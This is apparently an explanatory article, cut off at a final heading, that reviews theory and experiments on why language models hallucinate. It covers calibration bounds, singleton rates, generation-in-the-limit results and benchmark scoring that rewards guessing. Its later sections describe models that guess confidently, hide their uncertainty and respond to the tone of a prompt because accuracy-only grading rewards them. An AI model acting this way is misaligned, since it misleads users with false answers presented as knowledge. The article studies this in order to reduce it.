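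This needs a model flexible enough to imitate the dial, which large networks presumably are. It also concerns the cross-entropy on all text from the same source, while training measures cross-entropy only on a sample. A program that reproduces a random training document fits the sample very well and makes no errors if the documents contain none. But if the sample lacks 20% of what people write, the program puts all its probability on the other 80%, so its δ is 0.2, just enough to cancel the guaranteed errors. The program is also useless as a predictor, because it gives every new document a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy infinite.

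The best-known evidence that real base models are calibrated is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They show how often GPT-4's answers on a multiple-choice exam were right, compared with the probabilities it gave them. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the plots, point out that picking one of four letters differs from writing freely, which is the case their theorem covers.

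More recent evidence comes from a test closer to free writing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was right. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models were not.

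The proposed explanation for base models' calibration is that pretraining corrects errors in confidence that are easy to fix. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, slightly lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, so pretraining should lead to that correction. But the model can only make it if it can tell, before it starts to write, how likely it is to end up with each answer. As this account predicts, base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering.

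This suggests that base models are calibrated about the content of short answers as well as the next word, and that post-training tends to undo this calibration. It still does not measure δ, which compares shares of text on either side of a single threshold. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of long scientific answers, describes the earlier evidence as consistent on the difference in calibration between base and post-trained models.

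### A minimum error rate for birthdays

To turn the general inequality into a rate of hallucination, we need to know how often a model misjudges whether an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues can calculate this for arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. They assume that each question has a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen at random to be correct, independently of the answers to other questions. The training text either gives the correct answer or says "I don't know".

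The model learns nothing about the answers to questions that the training data never answer, so the important step is to treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. Suppose that the judge accepts 100 of a stranger's 365 possible birthdays. It rejects the true one with probability 265/365 and accepts a random wrong one with probability 100/365. These probabilities add up to 1 however many dates the judge accepts, and since valid texts and errors each make up half of the test, it misjudges half of the test on average. The diagonal argument from computability theory also fixes the truth after the model has answered, but it chooses the truth to make the model wrong. Here the truth is random, and the model fails because it has no information about it.

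On unanswered questions, then, the misjudged share is about one half. Doubling it, as the inequality does, gives the whole share of missing facts, and the singleton rate is a good estimate of that share. The theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple method that does almost as well as the theorem allows. It memorizes every answer in the training data. On the other questions it abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise it picks an answer at random. This method is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99% its error rate is no more than

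sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose that the singleton rate is 0.20, each person has 364 wrong dates, and δ is 0. The formulas then give the following results.

| Training examples | No calibrated model can be below | The memorizing method is at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
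| 100,000 | No limit (the formula gives a negative number) | 0.24 |

With 100 million examples, the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve is between about 0.18 and 0.20. The guaranteed minimum is much lower with 1 million examples because the proof has to allow for an unlucky sample. For N examples the allowance is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which is 0.015 for 100 million examples but 0.118 for 1 million. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for small training sets. The true error rate may still be near 0.20, so the lower minimum doesn't mean that models do better with less data.

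The theorem also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about celebrities would presumably see fewer errors.

### What a larger training set changes

More training text contains more birthdays, but how much this helps depends on how the mentions are distributed. Kalai and Vempala note that in long-tailed data, where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, even as the data grow. A larger corpus fills gaps in a smaller one, but it also adds new items that appear only once, such as details from the notes of a town meeting.

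Suppose facts are ranked from most to least common, and a fact's share of all mentions is proportional to 1/rank^1.25. The exponent 1.25 is assumed for illustration, not measured. In a corpus with N mentions, the facts that appear about once are those whose share is near 1/N. Their ranks are around N^0.8, so the number of such facts also grows as N^0.8. Dividing by N gives a singleton rate that falls as N^−0.2.

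The singleton rate falls slowly as the corpus grows. A hundredfold larger corpus cuts it by a factor of only about 2.5, from 20% to 8%, and getting from 20% to 2% would take 100,000 times as much text. Although facts that appear only once make up a shrinking share of mentions, they would still be about 80% of the distinct facts at every corpus size, which matches the constant fraction that Kalai and Vempala describe.

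The real curve could be better or worse than this. The number of birthdays is finite, so a growing corpus would eventually run out of new ones and the rate would drop faster. On the other hand, the theory assumes that the world doesn't change, but new people are born and new meetings take place. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which can leave a fact that had two mentions with only one.

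Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid the problem just by giving up calibration. A model's innovation rate is the probability that it writes a statement that is not in its training data. A model with an innovation rate of zero can't hallucinate in Kalai and Vempala's setting, where the training data are all true. A model with a higher rate will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, because most of the available new statements are false and it has no way to tell which. If one new statement in a million were true, such a model with an innovation rate of 10% would hallucinate almost 10% of the time.

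Das and Srivastava also prove a minimum hallucination rate that depends on the innovation rate and doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Their proof doesn't need the stronger of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about the missing facts. The version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem with weaker assumptions stops guaranteeing any errors once the training set is large enough, so it left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. More data can still help, but only by lowering the innovation rate.

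Their setting is unrealistic because it has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia. Even a correct sum would be a hallucination if no article contained it and sums were among the statements under study. So the theorem is informative only about facts that a model can't work out, such as birthdays.

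### Experiments on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (published in PNAS in February 2026), tested how the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination are related. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

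The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all of them were. In the latter case, a perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%. The theorem allows the lower rate only because these models were miscalibrated, and increasingly so as the singleton rate rose. Miao and Kearns tried to find exact coefficients for this relation, but these varied a lot with the type of model and the data. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

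They then fine-tuned (trained further on new text) four older transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, using synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. These models also hallucinated less when more of the facts were repeated.

In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training. With a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucination fell by roughly 40% in the smaller T5 model. The model's ability to complete a prompt such as a person's birthday barely changed, while a model trained normally kept improving slightly. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it produced those and less often produced facts it had barely learned. They warn that such a model may produce the repeated facts too often.

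In GPT-2, however, the same treatment made hallucination worse. Repeating examples at the start of training instead reduced hallucination in GPT-2 by 8–10% but left T5's final rate unchanged. The theorem is compatible with these outcomes because miscalibration lowers the minimum possible rate of hallucination but does not necessarily lower the actual rate.

The Nature paper cites these results as largely confirming its theory. But they come from small models and artificial facts, and the check isn't entirely independent. PNAS lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and institutions of Adam Kalai and Santosh S. Vempala.

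### Invented references and other errors

The singleton rate doesn't explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Authors want people to know about their work, so a published paper tends to appear on web pages, in CVs, in indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Few references should therefore be singletons, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references.

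In May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama to 2007 at MIT.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may cause errors of this kind, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it.

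The inequality does cover poor models, because a model that represents something badly will also judge it badly. The paper's clearest example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to continue either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of", so it gives each ending the same probability after either prompt. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it learns from.

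Such errors can disappear when the model improves. DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word letter by letter and gets the count right. But this kind of improvement won't supply a stranger's birthday if it isn't in the training data.

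OpenAI's paper lists further causes of error. Some questions take too much computation to answer, such as what an encrypted message says. Others resemble little or nothing in the training data. A model may go wrong when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, perhaps because the comparison rarely appears in writing. Real training data also contain falsehoods, which a base model may repeat.

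For arbitrary facts, errors are guaranteed only while δ stays small, and cross-entropy keeps it small only during pretraining. Kalai and Vempala warn in their introduction against interpreting their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In a December 2025 talk, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero.

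## Can a model produce varied new text without ever being wrong?

A program can avoid every falsehood by repeating true documents or always answering "I don't know", but people also want new text on a wide range of subjects. Since 2024, a group of theorists has studied how much novelty and range a program has to give up to avoid errors. Their basic results need no assumptions about calibration, the model's architecture or how often facts appear in the training data.

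### Generating from an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets up the problem as a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The algorithm knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and shows the algorithm only strings from that language, one at a time and in any order. It must eventually show every string in the target.

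After each example, the algorithm outputs a string it hasn't seen. It gets no feedback on whether the string was valid. It wins if, from some step on, it outputs only new strings from the target. If the target is the set of true statements, winning means the algorithm eventually stops hallucinating but keeps producing new statements.

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a game with the same examples but a harder goal, to name the target language correctly from some step onwards. He proved that this is impossible in general, even for regular languages, a simple class that a machine with fixed memory can recognize. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages allow it, and few interesting ones do. The main obstacle is overgeneralization. If the algorithm guesses a language that is too large, every later example fits the guess, so nothing reveals the mistake.

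Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is possible for every list of candidate languages. At step t, their algorithm takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that don't contain all the examples seen so far. Of the rest, it keeps each language that is contained in every remaining language before it on the list. These languages are nested, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the smallest.

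This works because the examples eventually eliminate every earlier candidate that lacks part of the target, so the target joins the sequence permanently. The smallest language in the sequence is then either the target or a subset of it, so all its strings are valid. The algorithm can therefore generate valid strings even if it never identifies which language in the sequence is the target.

### All the positive integers, or all but one

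*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an example that uses the integers, simplified slightly here to the positive integers. Suppose the target is either the set of all positive integers or that set with any one number missing.

An algorithm can win by always outputting the largest number it has seen plus one. If 5 is missing, this rule gives an invalid output whenever the largest number so far is 4. But the adversary must eventually show a number above 5, and from then on every output is valid. If the algorithm also skips past its own earlier outputs, it never repeats a number, so it makes at most one error in the whole game. However, it can never be sure that it won't make that error on the next step.

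Now suppose the algorithm must cover every valid number. From some step onwards, the set of numbers it could output must be exactly the valid numbers that the adversary hasn't shown yet. No algorithm can do this, because it can't distinguish an invalid number from a valid one that the adversary hasn't shown yet.

To exploit this, the adversary withholds 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. If it did this forever, 1 would be the missing number, so a successful generator must eventually drop 1 from its range. Suppose the generator drops 1 once the adversary has reached 10. The adversary then shows 1, withholds 11, and continues from 12 until the generator drops 11.

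| Numbers shown so far | Number withheld | The generator's range when it drops that number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 1 | 11 and above |
| 1 to 10, 12 to 20 | 11 | 21 and above |
| 1 to 20, 22 to 50 | 21 | 51 and above |

The adversary repeats this forever and eventually shows every number it withheld, so the target is all the positive integers. But the generator has wrongly left out a valid number infinitely many times, so it never settles on the correct range. If the generator instead never drops some withheld number, the adversary never shows that number, and the generator fails on the language that lacks it.

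### The general theorem about breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that the same problem affects most interesting lists of languages. They also show that it doesn't depend on a hostile adversary. In their main setting, the algorithm trains on n random examples from a distribution that gives a positive probability to every string in the target K and to no others. Let Sₙ be the set of training examples and Gₙ the resulting generator. There are two requirements:

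- Consistency: the probability that range(Gₙ) ⊆ K \ Sₙ tends to 1 as n grows.
- Breadth: the probability that range(Gₙ) ⊇ K \ Sₙ tends to 1 as n grows.

K \ Sₙ is the set of valid strings not among the training examples. Consistency rules out invalid outputs and breadth rules out omissions, so together they require the algorithm's range to be exactly K \ Sₙ. An algorithm without breadth suffers from mode collapse, a term from research on an earlier kind of generative model that tended to produce only a few types of output.

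The theorem is that if a list of languages doesn't allow identification in Gold's game, no generator can both be consistent and have breadth, provided a program can decide, for any given string, whether the generator could ever output it. Generators that write one token at a time, as language models do, meet this condition. The proof needs the condition in order to compare the generator's range with the candidate languages, string by string. If the range matched the target exactly, this comparison would identify the target, which would contradict Gold's and Angluin's results.

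Charikar and Pabbaraju then found a list of languages on which every generator fails, whether or not it meets this condition. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) drops the condition and shows that a generator can be valid and have full breadth exactly when the list meets Angluin's condition. Angluin's condition requires every language L on the list to have a "tell-tale", which is a finite set of strings from L that no proper subset of L on the list contains. The integer example doesn't meet Angluin's condition, because any finite set of positive integers is also contained in a language on the list that lacks some other number.

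These definitions depend only on whether a string has a positive probability, however small. A standard language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so its range includes every string unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens. Such a model has breadth, but it counts as hallucinating even if it writes a falsehood only once in a trillion documents. In the integer example, a generator that could output any unseen number would have at most one invalid number in its range. The theorem therefore rules out perfection but doesn't establish any rate of error.

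### How much a valid generator can cover

A natural compromise is to let the generator miss a finite number of valid strings, which Kalavasis and colleagues call approximate breadth. This is enough to solve the integer example. A generator that can produce exactly the numbers above the largest one shown will eventually produce only valid numbers and miss only finitely many.

Other lists are harder. In one adapted from an example by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, each language consists of the multiples of some power of two plus any finite set of other numbers. The target may be all the positive integers, which are the multiples of 2⁰. But whatever numbers the adversary has shown so far, the list also contains a language with just those numbers and the multiples of 1,024. A cautious generator might keep to multiples of 1,024, then of 2,048, and so on. Its outputs would always be valid, but they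 would make up a vanishing share of the target.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that approximate breadth is impossible for lists like this one and for the regular languages. They also show that if a generator's range must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is exactly as hard to achieve as full breadth. This requirement seems closer to practice, because developers eventually stop training a model and release it.

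A generator can do better if it only has to cover a certain share of the target's strings and may miss infinitely many. To define this share, we rank the strings, for example by importance, and see what fraction of the first n the algorithm ever outputs, as n grows. The first such algorithm, by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, guaranteed at least 1/8, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). They later raised this to 1/2 for every list of languages.

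One half is the most any algorithm could guarantee, even if it knew the target from the start, because the algorithm and the adversary each produce one string per turn, and a string no longer counts as new once the adversary has shown it. If the algorithm produced 99 strings per turn, the limit would be 99%.

This result is compatible with the impossibility of breadth because it counts everything the algorithm outputs during an endless game in which it keeps learning, whereas breadth concerns what a generator could output at one time. A guarantee of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that a finished model could produce half of all valid text.

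A generator with a high overall share can still leave large gaps. For example, if we remove every block from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k from the positive integers, the removed blocks get longer and longer, but the share that remains tends to 100%. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, prove that on some lists, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Language models represent similar texts as nearby points in a space, so Kleinberg and Wei compare such a region to a topic that a model barely covers.

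The later paper *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) calculates how much local coverage is possible when the strings lie along a line. The best guarantee for a target can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible on one target may be unable to do so on another. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show how large the gaps would be for human writing.

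Allowing a generator to make more errors doesn't always let it cover more of a language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that may make errors forever, provided that the long-run share of errors stays below a limit. It constructs collections of languages for which an algorithm can reach a certain error rate and a certain coverage, but can't lower the error rate even if it covers almost nothing, or increase the coverage even if it makes more errors. But these collections are too large to write as a numbered list, even an infinite one. Since all possible computer programs fit on such a list, the collections must include languages that no program can recognize, which makes them a poor model of what chatbots learn.

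### What labelled errors change

All of these limits assume that the algorithm sees only valid strings, which can never refute a guess that is too large. Gold showed that identification becomes possible for any numbered list of languages if the adversary shows every string, labelled valid or invalid. In the integer example, the algorithm can assume that no number is missing until it sees one labelled "invalid", which refutes that guess and identifies the target exactly.

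Kalavasis and colleagues use Gold's result to show that, with such labels, a generator can have both consistency and breadth for every numbered list. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. They see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training, because such feedback identifies wrong outputs.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a separate program could detect hallucinations. Their detector is given examples from the target language and can check whether a given model would output any string. It must eventually settle on a correct answer about whether the model ever outputs a string outside the target language.

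Hallucinations can provably be detected from correct examples alone exactly when the target language can be identified from them. A program that can identify the target can check the model's outputs against it. Conversely, a program can identify the target by running a detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. As examples accumulate, the first candidate that fits all of them and in which the detector finds no hallucinations will eventually be the target.

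With labelled errors, detection is possible for every numbered list. The detector checks whether the model would output any statement labelled false, and reports a hallucination if it would. But this catches an error only after that exact error has appeared with a label, and the proof assumes that every possible falsehood eventually does. For example, learning that Adam Kalai's birthday is not 3 July doesn't rule out 15 June, or any date for anyone else.

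Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong. Their detector also judges the model as a whole, so it would flag a model that could produce even one falsehood. For future work, they suggest testing whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, which would be more useful in practice.

As practical evidence that labels help, they cite Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained a classifier on a language model's internal states using sentences labelled true or false. The classifier clearly outperformed methods based on the probabilities the model gave to sentences. This agrees with the theory, but the theory doesn't explain how a limited number of labels could be enough. A classifier can presumably recognize new errors only if they have something in common with the labelled ones.

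### What infinite games imply for finite models

The positive theorems guarantee that errors eventually stop, but they generally don't give a time. In the integer example, the rule of adding one to the largest number is safe after five different examples if the missing number is 5, but it may need a billion if the missing number is a billion. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that for every numbered list of possible targets, some algorithm stops making errors after a number of different examples that depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number that is the same for every target. Calculating it for a chatbot would require a list of every candidate for the set of true statements, which nobody has.

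The impossibility of breadth also depends on there being infinitely many candidate languages. A chatbot's replies have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible replies and finitely many candidate languages, each being a possible set of valid replies. A learner can identify the correct language from any finite list, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real chatbot.

In practice this helps very little. Suppose the integers in the example stop at a million. After seeing 999,999 of them, an algorithm still can't tell whether the last one isn't in the set or just hasn't come up yet. A language model's training data leave out far more than one item, and any plausible statement they lack could be false, or true but unrecorded. A model that learns only from correct text can avoid such statements and produce less varied text, or make them and sometimes be wrong. For arbitrary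 facts such as birthdays, the singleton rate estimates how often the model faces this choice.

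## Does grading by accuracy teach models to guess?

Post-training could in principle teach an assistant to admit what it doesn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess because of how researchers score them. The argument combines three claims:

- On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining never gives the best expected score.
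- Most leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, work this way.
- Developers use benchmark scores to choose their models, data and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues prove the claim about expected scores and support the claim about leading tests with a survey of ten benchmarks. They offer much less evidence about what developers do.

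### Why abstaining never gives the best expected score

Suppose a question has a finite number of plausible responses, and the grader gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to wrong responses and abstentions. At least one response is correct, though the model may not know which. The responses' chances of being correct therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one response has a chance above zero. Its expected score equals that chance, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

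The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly. If it guesses on 3,650 such questions, it can expect about 10 points and 3,640 false statements. A model that abstains every time makes no false statements but ranks lower on accuracy because it gets no points.

As OpenAI's 2025 preprint points out, the proof also covers models that search the web, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful. But the proof assumes that "I don't know" is never the right answer, which isn't true of every test. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, is about who likely planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. The correct option is that nobody can tell.

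Accuracy grading gives a model a reason to answer, but not necessarily a reason to sound sure. If a model picks option B on a multiple-choice test and adds that it is only guessing, it can get the same point as a model that claims to be certain. Some hedges do lose points, such as "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a date. But the proof doesn't explain why a model would hide its doubts when it could state them without losing points.

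### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed four leaderboards in June 2025. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks. The other two leaderboards each cover a single benchmark. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields. Together the four leaderboards use ten benchmarks.

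| How a response earns credit | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right option | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Picking the right option or matching a reference answer | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Matching a reference answer in mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Passing automatic checks | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Some |

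Even WildBench, which uses requests from real users, may favor guessing over abstaining. Its instructions suggest a rating of 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would include most abstentions. A "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

Grading mistakes can reward guessing even more. Several of these benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers to math problems. Answer keys also contain errors. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. When the key is wrong, a model gets a point for giving the same wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer.

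The survey covers only ten benchmarks and describes the leaderboards of mid-2025. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know", and Artificial Analysis now publishes a ranking that deducts points for wrong answers. But Ravikumar found that four well-known benchmarks from 2019 to 2021 also gave no credit for abstaining, so the pattern isn't limited to the surveyed benchmarks.

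Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show that this error does not measure hallucination. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and 100% when they are all correct.

Researchers have published many tests designed to measure hallucination. In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues explain why adding more may not help by comparing hallucination to chatbots' habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't affect a model's score on other tests. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on every accuracy-based test where some of its guesses would have been right. A better score on one hallucination test may not make up for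 those losses, so they want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks.

### How much a wrong answer should cost

The standard remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from giving it. This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if

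p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The last column of the table shows the expected score of a model that answers when it is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence threshold | Expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving credit for abstaining works just as well. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula yields 3, which is the figure in Nature. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

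Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, deduct points for wrong answers. Candidates are told about the deduction, so they know when a guess is worthwhile. Most language model tests with penalties have applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses one point, for example, the prompt includes that rule and tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

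Stating the penalty for wrong answers also means that developers do not have to agree on a single one, which they would be unlikely to do because the right penalty depends on the use. One model can then adapt to each penalty and do well under all of them. Without that information, a model that suits a penalty of 1 will guess too much under a penalty of 9, and no model can be best under both unless it is always right.

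### Two models with and without permission to guess

Kalai and colleagues tested these ideas on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. One question, which uses the full name of the Mexican general Santa Anna, is about the years he was vice president. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, says that a model should answer as many questions correctly as it can and skip those it isn't confident about. But companies often report only a model's accuracy on the test.

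In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini, both from OpenAI. They asked the questions first without mentioning scoring (a closed rubric), then with the scoring stated (an open rubric) and no penalty for wrong answers, so the prompt gave the models reason to always guess. The closed-rubric figures come from a new run, so they differ from the ones OpenAI published in 2025.

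| Model and rubric | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, open with no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, open with no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the closed rubric, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, by 13.9 points to 12.9. When the instructions to both models favor guessing, GPT-5-mini also has the higher accuracy. The closed-rubric accuracy is therefore misleading about which model has more knowledge, because o4-mini was guessing and GPT-5-mini mostly wasn't.

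The table also shows that when GPT-5-mini abstained, its answer would usually have been wrong. When the prompt required it to guess, its abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct. One sentence in the prompt raised the error share from about 21% to 77%, so how often this model hallucinates depends heavily on whether it answers or abstains, not only on its knowledge.

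None of these error shares describes everyday use. As Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* notes, the questions were difficult for GPT-4 by design.

### Checking two answers against each other

The larger experiment tested whether a score would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In this method, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". This can catch invented answers because a model that invents a date, for example, will often invent a different one the second time.

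In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the instructions for the paper's code, titled *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The next table shows the results with a closed rubric. Its figures for wrong answers are the differences between the paper's scores with penalties of 0 and 1, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

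| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right one. Most users would probably welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

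With an open rubric, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. The following scores are in points per 100 questions.

| Model | No penalty, without the method | No penalty, with the method | Penalty of 1, without the method | Penalty of 1, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

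Without a penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree. The gains of one or two points here therefore come from having two tries, not from the method that reduced the errors. They still show that a developer could use both versions without losing accuracy.

A penalty changes the incentive even without an open rubric. If we deduct a point for each error in the closed-rubric results, the check raises GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 and also raises the other three models' scores. An open rubric has the added benefit that a cautious model no longer loses accuracy by abstaining when it should have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got 37% right when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 46% when the prompt told it to guess.

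All four models were badly overconfident at the higher penalties. Without the check, each had a negative score with penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that less than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough.

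Models may also be responding to the tone of the prompt more than to the threshold. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025) reports an experiment in which prompts to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, praised either caution or competence. Praise for caution reduced confident errors and slightly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length, while praise for competence led to shorter and riskier answers. If vague encouragement changes a model's errors, an open rubric with one penalty can't show whether the model is responding to the penalty itself. Comparing several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, is a better test.

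A more basic limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot. A model could do well on open rubrics by abstaining only when a prompt mentions penalties, and still guess otherwise. They say closed rubrics better resemble real use in this respect and could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

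### Do benchmark scores shape training?

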